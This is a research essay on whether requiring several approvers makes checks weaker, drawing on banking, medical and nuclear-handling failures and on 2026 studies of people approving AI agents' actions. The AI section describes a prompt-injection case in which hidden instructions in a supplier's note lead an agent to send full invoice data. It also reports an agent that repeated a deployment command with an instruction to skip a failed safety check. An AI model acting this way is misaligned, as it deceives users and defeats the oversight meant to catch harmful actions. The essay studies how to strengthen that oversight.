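Another Meta experiment gives a reason to distrust predictions based on past records. The company wanted to spread code reviews more evenly by recommending less busy reviewers. Using 1.2 million past reviews, the researchers estimated that this would cut the top recommended reviewer's workload by 73%. When they tried it on 28,000 authors, the cut was only 18%, because authors passed over unsuitable people and chose someone further down the list. Estimates of how one radiologist would perform alone are similar predictions, based on what first readers did under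 double reading and on the assumption that nobody would behave differently without a second reader.

### Counting reviewers and counting defects

Comparing code changes that had many reviewers with changes that had few can mislead us about what each reviewer adds, because authors usually ask more people to look at changes that worry them. Nurses' optional double-checks raise the same problem. Suppose a company has 1,000 routine changes, of which 20 contain a serious fault, and 1,000 risky ones, of which 200 do. One reviewer reads each routine change and catches 60% of the faults, missing 8. Three reviewers read each risky change and together catch 90%, missing 20.

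| | Routine changes, one reviewer | Risky changes, three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 20 | 200 |
| Faults caught | 12 | 180 |
| Faults missed | 8 | 20 |

With three reviewers, 20 faults in the risky changes reached customers, whereas a single reviewer with the same 60% catch rate would have let 80 through. Comparing raw counts between changes read by three reviewers and changes read by one would misrepresent this benefit. Two and a half times as many faults reached customers after three reviewers as after one, which could suggest that extra reviewers do harm. Three reviewers also found 15 times as many faults, which could exaggerate how much the extra reviewers help.

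Adjusting for the size of a change and the experience of its author would remove part of this bias, but the records may not include what made the author nervous. A company could avoid the bias by randomly assigning one, two or three reviewers to similar changes and then counting the defects that appear later. Meta's experiments show that a large company can randomise its review process during normal work, but to learn about detection, a company would have to count defects as well as hours.

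### Why screening may suit a second reader

Mammogram readers are experienced specialists. English readers must be accredited and read at least 5,000 cases a year, and the Dutch radiologists each read at least 10,000. This experience may be why the second reader finds cancers that the first missed, but the screening studies can't test that explanation because every reader in them met the standard. In the 2026 trial with nurses, the second check helped experienced nurses but not early-career ones, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it.

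Each reader also records a separate verdict, whereas two nurses often agree on an answer together. This difference is the best-tested explanation. The English and Dutch comparisons of hidden and visible verdicts are directly relevant, but their results differ on how hiding verdicts affects the number of cancers caught. In the experiment with simulated train routes, pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

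Later feedback could give readers a reason to stay careful even though a colleague will read the same images. English centres review interval cancers every month, and their readers compare their own results with their peers' and take an annual test on a set of images. In one of the Berlin experiments, promising students individual feedback was enough to restore their effort. Nobody has tested whether feedback has the same effect on mammogram readers, since all the English centres provide it. Code reviewers, by contrast, may never learn that a fault they approved caused trouble months later.

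A second person may also be more useful when the task is clearer, though neither the screening studies nor Meta's experiments varied how clear the task was. Both readers of a mammogram look at the same images and decide whether to recall the woman, so one can fully stand in for the other. A code reviewer may be looking for faults, suggesting a tidier design or learning how a colleague's program works, so two reviewers can approve a change after examining different things.

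## Cases in which every approver signed

Screening records can show how often a second reader finds what the first missed, but not what either was thinking. Judges and official investigators who study a single failure can ask each approver what he looked at and what he expected the others to do. Their findings help separate social loafing from other causes. An approver loafed if he would have looked harder had he been the only approver. If he misunderstood the screen, lacked the facts, gave way to a colleague or didn't know that the check was his job, he might have made the same mistake working alone.

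### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank had to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent them almost $900 million, enough to repay the loan in full. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the interest was part of a restructuring of Revlon's loans, most of which weren't due for another three years. Staff entered the payment in a program called Flexcube, which calculated each lender's interest and routed the money.

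Judge Jesse Furman described the approval procedure in a ruling of February 2021, after a trial in New York. Citibank called it "six-eye" approval because three people had to look at each payment. One employee of a contractor in India entered the payment, another checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in the United States gave final approval.

Flexcube could pay this interest only if the staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal, the sum Revlon had borrowed, from leaving the bank, they needed to divert it to an internal account. According to the program's manual, they had to fill in three fields to do this, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The first man filled in only "principal", and the other two also believed this was enough.

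The second man emailed the third for approval and noted that the principal was set to go to the internal account. The third replied that it looked good and that the principal was going there. The request had primed this check by including the expected answer. When the second man released the payment, he saw a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt asking whether to continue. The warning didn't give the amount. He expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked yes.

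Loafing probably wasn't the main cause. All three men misunderstood the "principal" field in the same way, so looking at it longer wouldn't have helped. Sagan warned about this kind of common-mode error. Checking the manual would have helped, but nobody can tell whether any of the three would have done so as the only approver. A warning that showed the total about to leave the bank would have been more useful than a fourth approver with the same training, because anyone could have compared that total with the $7.8 million in interest.

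Citibank discovered the error in a routine review the next day. Some lenders returned their share, but others refused, and Furman ruled that those who refused could keep about $500 million. An appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### Shipman's cremation certificates

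Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, killed at least 215 patients over 24 years. Other doctors countersigned the papers for many of the cremations. Shipman lied to these doctors, whereas the man who asked for approval at Citibank believed what he wrote.

Smith (2003), in *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths by Coroners*, the third report of the public inquiry she chaired, describes the system then used in England and Wales. A burial needed a medical certificate from only one doctor. Cremation destroys evidence, so it needed three doctors, who shared fees of just under £100. The doctor who had treated the patient completed Form B. A second doctor was supposed to make their own enquiries and confirm the cause of death on Form C. A medical referee at the crematorium then examined the forms and authorised the cremation if they were in order.

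Ten local doctors signed most of Shipman's Forms C. Shipman usually visited one of them and gave a long and persuasive account of the patient's illness and death. He didn't offer the medical records, and the doctor didn't ask for them. The doctor later went to the funeral director's premises, looked at the body, often briefly, and signed. The doctor also had to state on Form C whether he or she had questioned a nurse, a relative or anyone else who knew about the death. The answer to all these questions was nearly always "no", and the local crematorium accepted that. Since the referee worked from the forms, all three signatures usually depended on Shipman's account.

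Most of the ten hadn't realised they were supposed to check the first doctor as well as the diagnosis. Some called the procedure "form-filling". They would not have certified a death themselves without knowing its cause, so they assumed Shipman wouldn't either. Some also found Shipman intimidating and said they couldn't have expressed doubt about his opinion.

The second doctors clearly made little effort, but this seems to be because they thought the check was pointless, not because a referee was also involved. Smith found the same attitude among doctors elsewhere in the country. In 1971, about four years before Shipman began killing, a government committee had called the Form C procedure valueless and recommended abolishing it, because the committee considered the risk of secret murder negligible. The second doctors came closer to social loafing when they treated Shipman's willingness to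 certify a death as a reason not to investigate it.

More effort would have helped only if it had gone into reading the forms or talking to relatives. Smith concluded that even the most thorough examination of a victim's body would not have raised suspicion. A doctor might have found an injection mark, but Shipman could easily have explained it. Careful reading of Form B would sometimes have revealed odd features or contradictions, and a conversation with a relative would have provided an account that Shipman didn't control. New Law Journal's *Shipman measures* (2007) similarly reports that the referees might have caught him earlier if families had been able to tell them about unexpected symptoms.

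Shipman also chose his approvers. If one doctor had refused to sign, Shipman could have gone to another with lower standards, or returned to the first doctor later and claimed that the coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths, had accepted the cause of death. An approver has a real veto only if the requester can't replace anyone who refuses.

Individual deaths also looked less suspicious than the pattern they formed. Norman Beenstock signed 18 Forms C for Shipman between 1980 and 1993. Shipman had killed six of those patients, but over about six years, and Smith didn't think Beenstock could have been expected to notice an excess.

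Linda Reynolds joined a practice in Hyde in 1996 and noticed that she was signing more Forms C than she had at her previous practice. She also noticed that Shipman had often been present when the patient died, which was very unusual for a family doctor. Her partners' innocent explanation was that he had many elderly patients and was known for visiting them unannounced. Then a funeral director told one of the partners that many of the dead were elderly women who had been sitting in a chair, fully dressed and with no sign of illness.

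In March 1998 Reynolds reported the practice's concerns to the coroner. The police investigated, failed to detect the murders and closed the case within a month. Shipman then killed three more patients. Press Gazette credits a victim's daughter with first bringing the affair to the authorities' proper attention. She had gone to the police about a will Shipman had forged in her mother's name.

England and Wales have since abolished the second doctor's form. *The Cremation (England and Wales) Regulations 2008 guidance for crematorium medical referees* describes the new arrangements, in which a senior doctor called a medical examiner reviews the cause of death. The family can also ask questions and raise concerns, so the check no longer depends only on what one doctor tells another.

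### The missiles that left Minot

On 29 August 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota towed two pylons, the racks that hang under a bomber's wings, to a B-52. Each pylon held six cruise missiles. The Air Force was moving the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana and meant them to carry harmless payloads instead of warheads, but the six missiles on one pylon still had their nuclear warheads. Anyone at Minot with a flashlight could have discovered this. The bomber flew to Barksdale with the warheads the next day.

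Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, reconstructed the events for the Air Force after interviewing more than 70 witnesses. Four checks should have revealed the warheads before take-off:

| Who | What they had to do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Handling team | Shine a flashlight into a small window in each missile and read the payload label | Left the shelter with the pylon after 22 minutes, too soon to have checked all five packages stored there |
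| Tow drivers | Confirm the payload before attaching the trailer | Neither driver confirmed it |
| Munitions controller | Confirm the status of both pylons before allowing the move | Gave permission without looking at the software that listed the warheads |
| Bomber's radar navigator | Check every missile before the flight | Checked one missile, on the harmless pylon |

The mistake began with an outdated schedule. Someone had substituted a different pylon, which the maintenance staff prepared for the flight, but supervisors worked from informal slides that still listed the original. On the morning of the move, the deputy head of the handling section phoned a maintenance supervisor, who insisted that the original pylon hadn't been through her shop. He promised to call her back, but the team at the shelter convinced him that the schedule was right, and he never did. Her consent wasn't one of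 the required checks, so her objection didn't delay the move.

Raaberg summed up the scheduling failure as "too much trust and no verification", with everyone assuming that the others were doing their jobs. One of the tow drivers admitted skipping his check because he was sure that his load, which was in fact the harmless one, had already been prepared. Some witnesses also said that drivers didn't inspect the missiles themselves if they had confirmation that the handling team had done so. This practice, the clearest sign of loafing in any of these cases, reduces two checks to one, and at Minot the handling team hadn't done its check.

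Other people failed for reasons that would have applied even if they had been the only checker. The controller testified that nobody had trained him to verify a pylon's status, and his supervisor confirmed that he had never taught his controllers to do so. The navigator said that crews learned to make only a spot check. Checking one missile at random would have had an even chance of finding a warhead, since six of the 12 missiles had one. Checking one missile on each side would certainly have found one, and most witnesses agreed that even a spot check should cover both pylons.

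The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I Report* blames a wider decline in focus, expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work. That decline would have weakened every check at once, making their failures correlated as well as lowering the effort put into each.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, Minot had once used orange cones and several placards to distinguish nuclear missiles from harmless ones, but by 2007 it relied on a sheet of paper. Only the harmless pylon had paper signs, so staff had to notice that the nuclear one had none, which is harder than noticing a sign that is there.

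A crew at Barksdale discovered the warheads while unloading the missiles on the evening of 30 August. *Bent Spear*, from The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, says that 36 hours had passed without anyone reporting the warheads missing.

Formal inspections had given little warning. The bomber wing at Minot had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996, although it failed another in 2003. General Larry Welch, who led the review for the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), told senators that the scope of inspections had become too thin, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. In June 2007, however, a two-person handling crew failed an unannounced test that included the check the handling team skipped in August. One of the two was on that August team.

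### An $81 trillion credit that a third employee caught

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. The original payments had got stuck in the bank's system, so an employee entered them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, approved it.

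About 90 minutes after the credit went through, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry within hours. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving.

The confusing screen explains the first employee's mistake well but the second's poorly. Someone typing an amount can easily overlook zeros that are already there, but the checker only had to compare $280 with a number in the trillions. The second employee either didn't look at the amount or looked without taking it in, much like the students who followed the nearly perfect robot. The cause could have been reliance on the first employee, haste or boredom, but the newspaper's account doesn't include the second employee's explanation.

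The third employee caught the error by seeing its effect on the balances, where a mistake that large was hard to miss, while the first two had worked on the payment itself. If the first employee had typed $2,800 instead of $280, the balances might not have looked odd to anyone. The case is therefore good evidence that a different source of information can expose a very large error, but weak evidence that a later check would catch an ordinary one.

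An organisation can rely on a later check only for actions it can still undo when the check takes place. The review that exposed the Revlon error worked, but the lenders already had the money, and Citibank took more than two years to settle the dispute. When the 2024 error was found, it was still an entry in the bank's own books, so the bank could reverse it.

### What case reports can't show

Under a unanimity rule, every disaster will have every approver's signature, whether the approvers usually catch one bad action in ten or 999 in 1,000. Suppose three approvers receive 1,000 badly wrong payments over ten years and stop 997 of them. The three that get through may end in court, and someone who reads only the rulings would think approval never works.

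Errors that an approver catches tend to leave little trace. If Citigroup's second employee had noticed the $81 trillion error, the first would have corrected it, and nobody outside the bank would have heard about it. According to the Financial Times, Citigroup recorded ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. But the bank defined near misses as wrong amounts that it processed and then recovered, so these figures leave out the errors that approvers stopped.

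A single case also cannot establish that anyone checked less carefully because others were checking too, since investigators cannot rerun the day with only one approver. Raaberg was confident that Minot's own bomber crews would have spotted the warheads, because they were better trained for these flights than the Barksdale crew. He may be right, but nobody tested this.

Approvers' accounts of one another are also less reliable when they may face punishment. Raaberg's report led to recommendations for discipline, and several witnesses used their right to remain silent. The head of the handling team said he had told two colleagues to check the missiles. One of them denied it and said he only had to open the doors because he was new to the job. A person who says "I thought he had checked it" may be remembering what he believed at the time or trying to share the blame.

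Hindsight also makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. Raaberg found it "simply baffling" that nobody noticed the missing paper signs, but he already knew which pylon held the warheads. In the Revlon case, the lenders received exactly what Revlon owed them, and Furman found that they had reasonably believed the payment was deliberate. He thought suspecting such a bank of a mistake that size would have been close to irrational. The appeals judges thought the error was obvious enough that a prudent lender would have asked questions.

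Smith took some care to avoid this trap. She judged the Hyde doctors by the standard of a reasonably competent and conscientious family doctor, and took account of their lack of training and their relationship with Shipman. One of the forms that Beenstock countersigned for a murdered patient gave confusing and contradictory times. Smith thought that, strictly, he should have had them corrected, but she didn't criticise him because the error would have looked like a slip at the time.

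## People approving the actions of AI systems

Court rulings and inquiries can't show how often an approver misses a bad action, but an experimenter who decides in advance which actions are bad can count the misses. In 2026 several research teams did this with people who approve AI agents' actions. Almost all of their evidence concerns one approver working alone.

### How much one approver misses

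In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. The screen described each action in plain language, with the amount, the recipient or the data involved.

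The analysis covers 113 people in three groups. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action as it came up. They approved 96 of 238 actions that exceeded the assistant's task, a miss rate of 40.3%. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

Some of the 96 approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if nobody had asked for it, and some people may have been glad of the help. Thirty of the 34, for example, let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was unlikely to do much harm. But in another group, Yan could compare some decisions with what participants had said beforehand. They approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

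Participants had no money or data at risk, and the first group spent about eight seconds on each action. That probably made them less careful than they would be with their own bank account. But more than a third of the requests were bad, which should have made them more careful.

Clearing away routine requests, which is often proposed as a way to sharpen an approver's attention, showed no sign of doing so in this short session. In the second group, an AI reviewer had already allowed eight of the necessary actions, so seven of the ten requests that reached the 44 participants were overreach. The participants approved 46% of those seven.

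The third group of 35 first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They had the weakest protection, with 148 of 245 overreaching actions (60%) going ahead. Most of their rules were "ask", and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, much as overcompensation would predict, but the experiment can't establish why they approved so much. Yan later added people to this group without random assignment, but those assigned at random show the same pattern. All three groups felt about equally in control.

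### What the approver can see

An approver can miss a bad action because the request leaves out the fact that makes it bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who doesn't know how the agent made the file has no reason to refuse.

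Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
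| The user's instructions and a log of every earlier step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more information. Rearranging the facts may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference could be anything from a 20-point fall in unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, approvers still let through 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the rearranged version.

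Hossain and colleagues don't compare adding a second approver with improving the screen, but their times allow it. Two people who each read the short description would together spend about 33 seconds on a request, the same as one person with the best screen. If their errors were independent, the two would let through 30% of unsafe requests and refuse 16% of safe ones. The one person with the best screen let through 24% and refused 14%. With so few people per screen, that gap could be chance. But two people who both lack the decisive fact would likely miss some of the same unsafe requests, so 30% is probably too low. For the same working time, a better screen looks at least as useful as a second approver.

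### Approval fatigue

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than the assistants in these experiments did. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to answer too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

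A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfect approver accepts nearly everything when few requests are dangerous. Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits to them, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they read something closely. But people can reject a plan as a matter of taste, so this figure doesn't mean that permission prompts are faulty nearly as often.

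Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because it measures how often people miss a dangerous command. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

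Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue, since the people who reach 50 prompts soonest are likely to be those who click fastest. Still, the bias would have to be very large for the true detection rate to be reassuring, given that the measured rate was 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

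If fatigue is as strong as these figures suggest, requiring a second approval could backfire by giving each approver more to read, even when nobody relies on a colleague to catch mistakes. Suppose two engineers each supervise an agent that sends 40 requests in a session. If both must approve everything, each has to answer 80. An approver who catches 17% of dangerous commands when fresh might then catch only 5% for much of the session, and two independent approvers at 5% catch just under 10% between them.

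For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people in the team experiments whose effort declined seldom noticed it.

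However, the respondents pay more attention to some requests than others. About three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration effort provided that dangerous requests look dangerous, but the auditor's file would not have looked dangerous.

Some interviewees also paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what it can damage. Of the behaviors in the study, this is the closest to relying on another approver. Paying less attention is reasonable as long as the sandbox works, just as skimming is reasonable after a colleague has read everything.

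For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including both actual damage and security flaws that could lead to it. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it means consenting to whatever code the file contains.

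Like other case reports, these can't provide a miss rate, but they suggest what a second approver would have had to do differently. In the 80 cases, a colleague who had also switched off the prompts would have added nothing. In the 31 cases, a colleague would have needed to open the script, which the first person could also have done.

Reviewers can also tire when there are few items and each takes minutes. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, by Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), describes how a company checks video advertisements that AI generates from product pages. One reviewer checked 60 advertisements without seeing what AI checkers had found. This reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the middle 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.9 and then to 1.5.

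The later advertisements weren't obviously better, since the same reviewer had marked 61%, 50% and 59% of scenes in the same three batches two weeks earlier, with the AI findings on screen. But this is an exploratory result from one person, and nobody verified the marks, so some of the early ones may have been false alarms. English mammogram readers also sped up during a session, without catching a significantly smaller share of cancers.

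### What a second approver would add

With a miss rate of 40%, two approvers whose misses are independent let through 16% of bad actions. If they always miss the same ones, the rate stays at 40%. Yan's figures for individual actions narrow this range a little, because they show how much the actions differed in difficulty. The last column below gives the chance that two people, deciding independently, would both approve:

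| Action outside the assistant's task | Approved by one person | Approved by two |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 78% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 12% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 12% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 12% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 12% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 10% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 4% |
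| Average | 40% | 20% |

Two approvers would therefore let through about 20% instead of 16%, because they would tend to approve the same actions. Nearly all of the difference comes from the phone call. Without it, one person misses 32% and two miss 11%, almost exactly what we would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates. So if the call was harmless, there is little reason here to fear that two approvers would miss the same harmful actions. However, seven simple actions are a narrow test, and none had a disguised purpose like that of the auditor's file.

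The calculation also assumes that each person would be as careful with a colleague as alone. In the simulated chemical plant, people with a partner made 25% fewer checks than people working alone. If each approver here caught 25% fewer bad actions, the individual miss rate would rise from 40% to 55%, and together the two would let through about 30%. If the individual miss rate rose to 63%, two independent approvers would let through about 40%, the same as one person working alone.

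Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command so often that adding a few more approvers like them would help very little, even if each decided independently. Two approvers with the same miss rate would both miss 75% of dangerous commands, and three would all miss 65%. It would take 16 to bring the combined miss rate below 10%.

The same experiment contains a rare measurement of dependence, though between a person and a machine. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the commands the testers saw. It blocked 937 and missed 116. The testers refused 15% of the commands it blocked, but only six of the 116 it missed (5%). The commands the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the reviewer's would have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%, compared with 9.5% if the testers' misses had been independent of the reviewer's. This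 estimate of dependence is less reliable if many testers saw the same few commands.

An AI reviewer can also make human reviewers' findings more alike by directing their attention. In the advertising study, reviewers who could see the AI's findings largely agreed about the problems it had flagged. In scenes that more than one person had reviewed, 30 of the 260 product problems flagged by the AI were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 26 of the 29 it had not flagged.

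The meaning of that second figure depends on whether the lone marks were correct. If they were, reviewers were very poor at finding what the AI had missed. Nearly all of these scenes had three reviewers, and their marks would overlap this little if each person found only about a tenth of the unflagged problems. The three together would then have missed almost three-quarters of them. If many of the lone marks were mistakes, the reviewers missed a smaller share. Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell which is closer to the truth, because the scenes have no independently established answers.

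### Two-person verification in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage to a list of names. An organisation using such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

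This is a unanimity rule with two approvers. The word "separately" suggests an independent double-check, but the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer, or the two to start from different information. Two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph can make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other.

The two-person verification rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second check for some of the people who most need it.

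The requirement isn't yet in force, so there is no record yet of how well pairs of verifiers perform under it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.

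Both verifiers receive the same suggested match, so automation bias could affect them together. The Act names this bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise its approach in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Article 14 requires providers to enable a system's overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on it. A provider could interpret this as requiring only a printed warning. Skitka's experiments give some reason to doubt that a warning is enough, although training beforehand helped with one kind of error.

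Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the explicit duty falls only on the provider, and not on the organisation that uses the system. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation controls workload, time pressure and staffing, which also influence automation bias. They argue that the organisation's general duty to assign competent and trained overseers should include making them aware of the bias, but the text doesn't say so.

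Enforcement would be difficult too. One wrong approval can't establish automation bias, because careful people also make mistakes, and a court may have no agreed correct answer to compare it with. Laux and Ruschemeier expect enforcement to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records, such as the time stamps on decisions. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research, so that the duty can change as the evidence does. They also warn that measures against automation bias could make overseers give too little weight to the system's outputs. Under a two-person rule, this overcorrection would multiply the false vetoes.

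### No direct test of several approvers

No published experiment appears to have varied how many people must approve an AI agent's actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, says that an organisation must define whether oversight is done by individuals or teams. It also says that the conditions for effective oversight in general "are yet to be understood".

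Studies of people judging AI actions provide the miss rates for a single approver and the evidence that showing that person more information helps. Everything about how these approvers would behave with a colleague is inferred from other settings. The expectation that they would become less diligent comes mainly from studies of students monitoring a simulated plant and nurses whose checks included planted errors. Estimates of how often two people miss the same thing come from studies of nurses and mammogram readers, and the evidence that individual feedback might help comes from the Berlin laboratory.

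The analogy is reasonable where the work is similar. An engineer who compares an agent's payment with an invoice does much the same work as a nurse who compares a syringe with a prescription. But nurses and mammogram readers don't face an attacker who writes instructions to make a harmful request look ordinary, and they don't receive requests as fast as a coding agent can produce them.

An agent can also try again after a refusal. When Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code looks for another way to proceed, usually a safer one. In one incident Anthropic describes, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent repeated the command with an instruction to skip the check. If two approvers together miss 16% of bad requests and an agent submits three versions of the same bad action, at least one version gets through 41% of the time, assuming the approvers judge each version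 independently. Similarly, Shipman could go to another doctor if one refused to sign.

A direct test would not be expensive. Yan paid participants $10 each, or about $1,200 for all 121 people who completed the study. A researcher could give everyone the same 18 actions and tell some that they alone decide, others that one more person must also approve, and others that two more must. The other approvers would not have to exist, just as participants in Latané and colleagues' experiment only had to believe that others were shouting with them. The researcher could also measure shared misses by comparing which actions different people approved.

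## Measures that keep each approver checking

Until someone runs such a test, organisations have to choose safeguards based on indirect evidence. Experiments with pairs support giving individual feedback and hiding each approver's answer from the others. Organisations can also hold approvers accountable, plant errors among the requests they review, give them different questions, or ask for a second approval only when it matters most. Most of the evidence on accountability and planted errors comes from people who were checking without a human partner.

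### Making approvers answer for their decisions

Holding approvers accountable for their own misses can remedy the decline in effort. In the exponential model, approvers who are penalized for missing a fault, even when a colleague catches it, check as carefully as they would alone.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated cockpit showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An organisation that judges approvers mainly by how fast they respond is holding them accountable for speed rather than for accuracy or overall performance.

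The same remedy was less successful with pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation bias* that holding pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, and Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less bias among people who felt accountable. But conscientiousness may cause both the feeling and the checking, so a rule meant to make pilots feel accountable might not make them check more. Professionals may also feel accountable already, in which case an instruction would add little.

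In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only 13 students, so the result is tentative. Accountability can also slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), 40 people worked with an AI partner, and those who expected to justify their strategy took longer.

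These experiments are about people relying on a machine, so they don't show whether accountability stops approvers from relying on one another. Conte and Jacobs's experiment is more relevant because some participants had human partners. Participants in that experiment slackened less when the experimenters could identify their work.

Accountability can also change what people decide without making them check more carefully. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but that people can make worse decisions when they try to anticipate what a third party wants. An approver may sign more readily if their manager complains about delays, or refuse anything unfamiliar if the manager has just had to explain an outage.

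A small calculation shows when defensive refusals pay. Suppose an approver thinks a request has probability p of being bad, and would lose M for approving a bad action and F for refusing a good one. Refusing has the lower expected loss when

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad for the approver as a false veto, he refuses any request that seems more than 5% likely to be bad. If the organisation raises this ratio above 99, the threshold falls below 1%. Where one request in 100 is bad, he could then protect himself by refusing everything unread. Even a milder shift blocks many good actions under a unanimity rule. If each approver's false-veto rate rises from 5% to 15%, three independent approvers together refuse 39% of good actions instead of 14%.

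An organisation can discourage blanket refusals by counting false vetoes too, or by requiring approvers to name the fault they object to. But these measures also give an approver with a vague but justified doubt a reason to sign.

Approvers can be accountable for the outcome of a decision or for the process they followed, a distinction that Sluga examines in *Hour of Judgment*. Outcomes are hard to judge here because most requests are good whether or not anyone checks them, and process is hard to judge because a log of opened documents doesn't prove attention. The organisation lacks a set of requests for which it already knows the right answer.

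### False guns in real luggage

Seeded errors provide those answers, and airports have used them for decades. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), US Federal Aviation Administration officials introducing the technique at checkpoints hoped it would make screeners more diligent.

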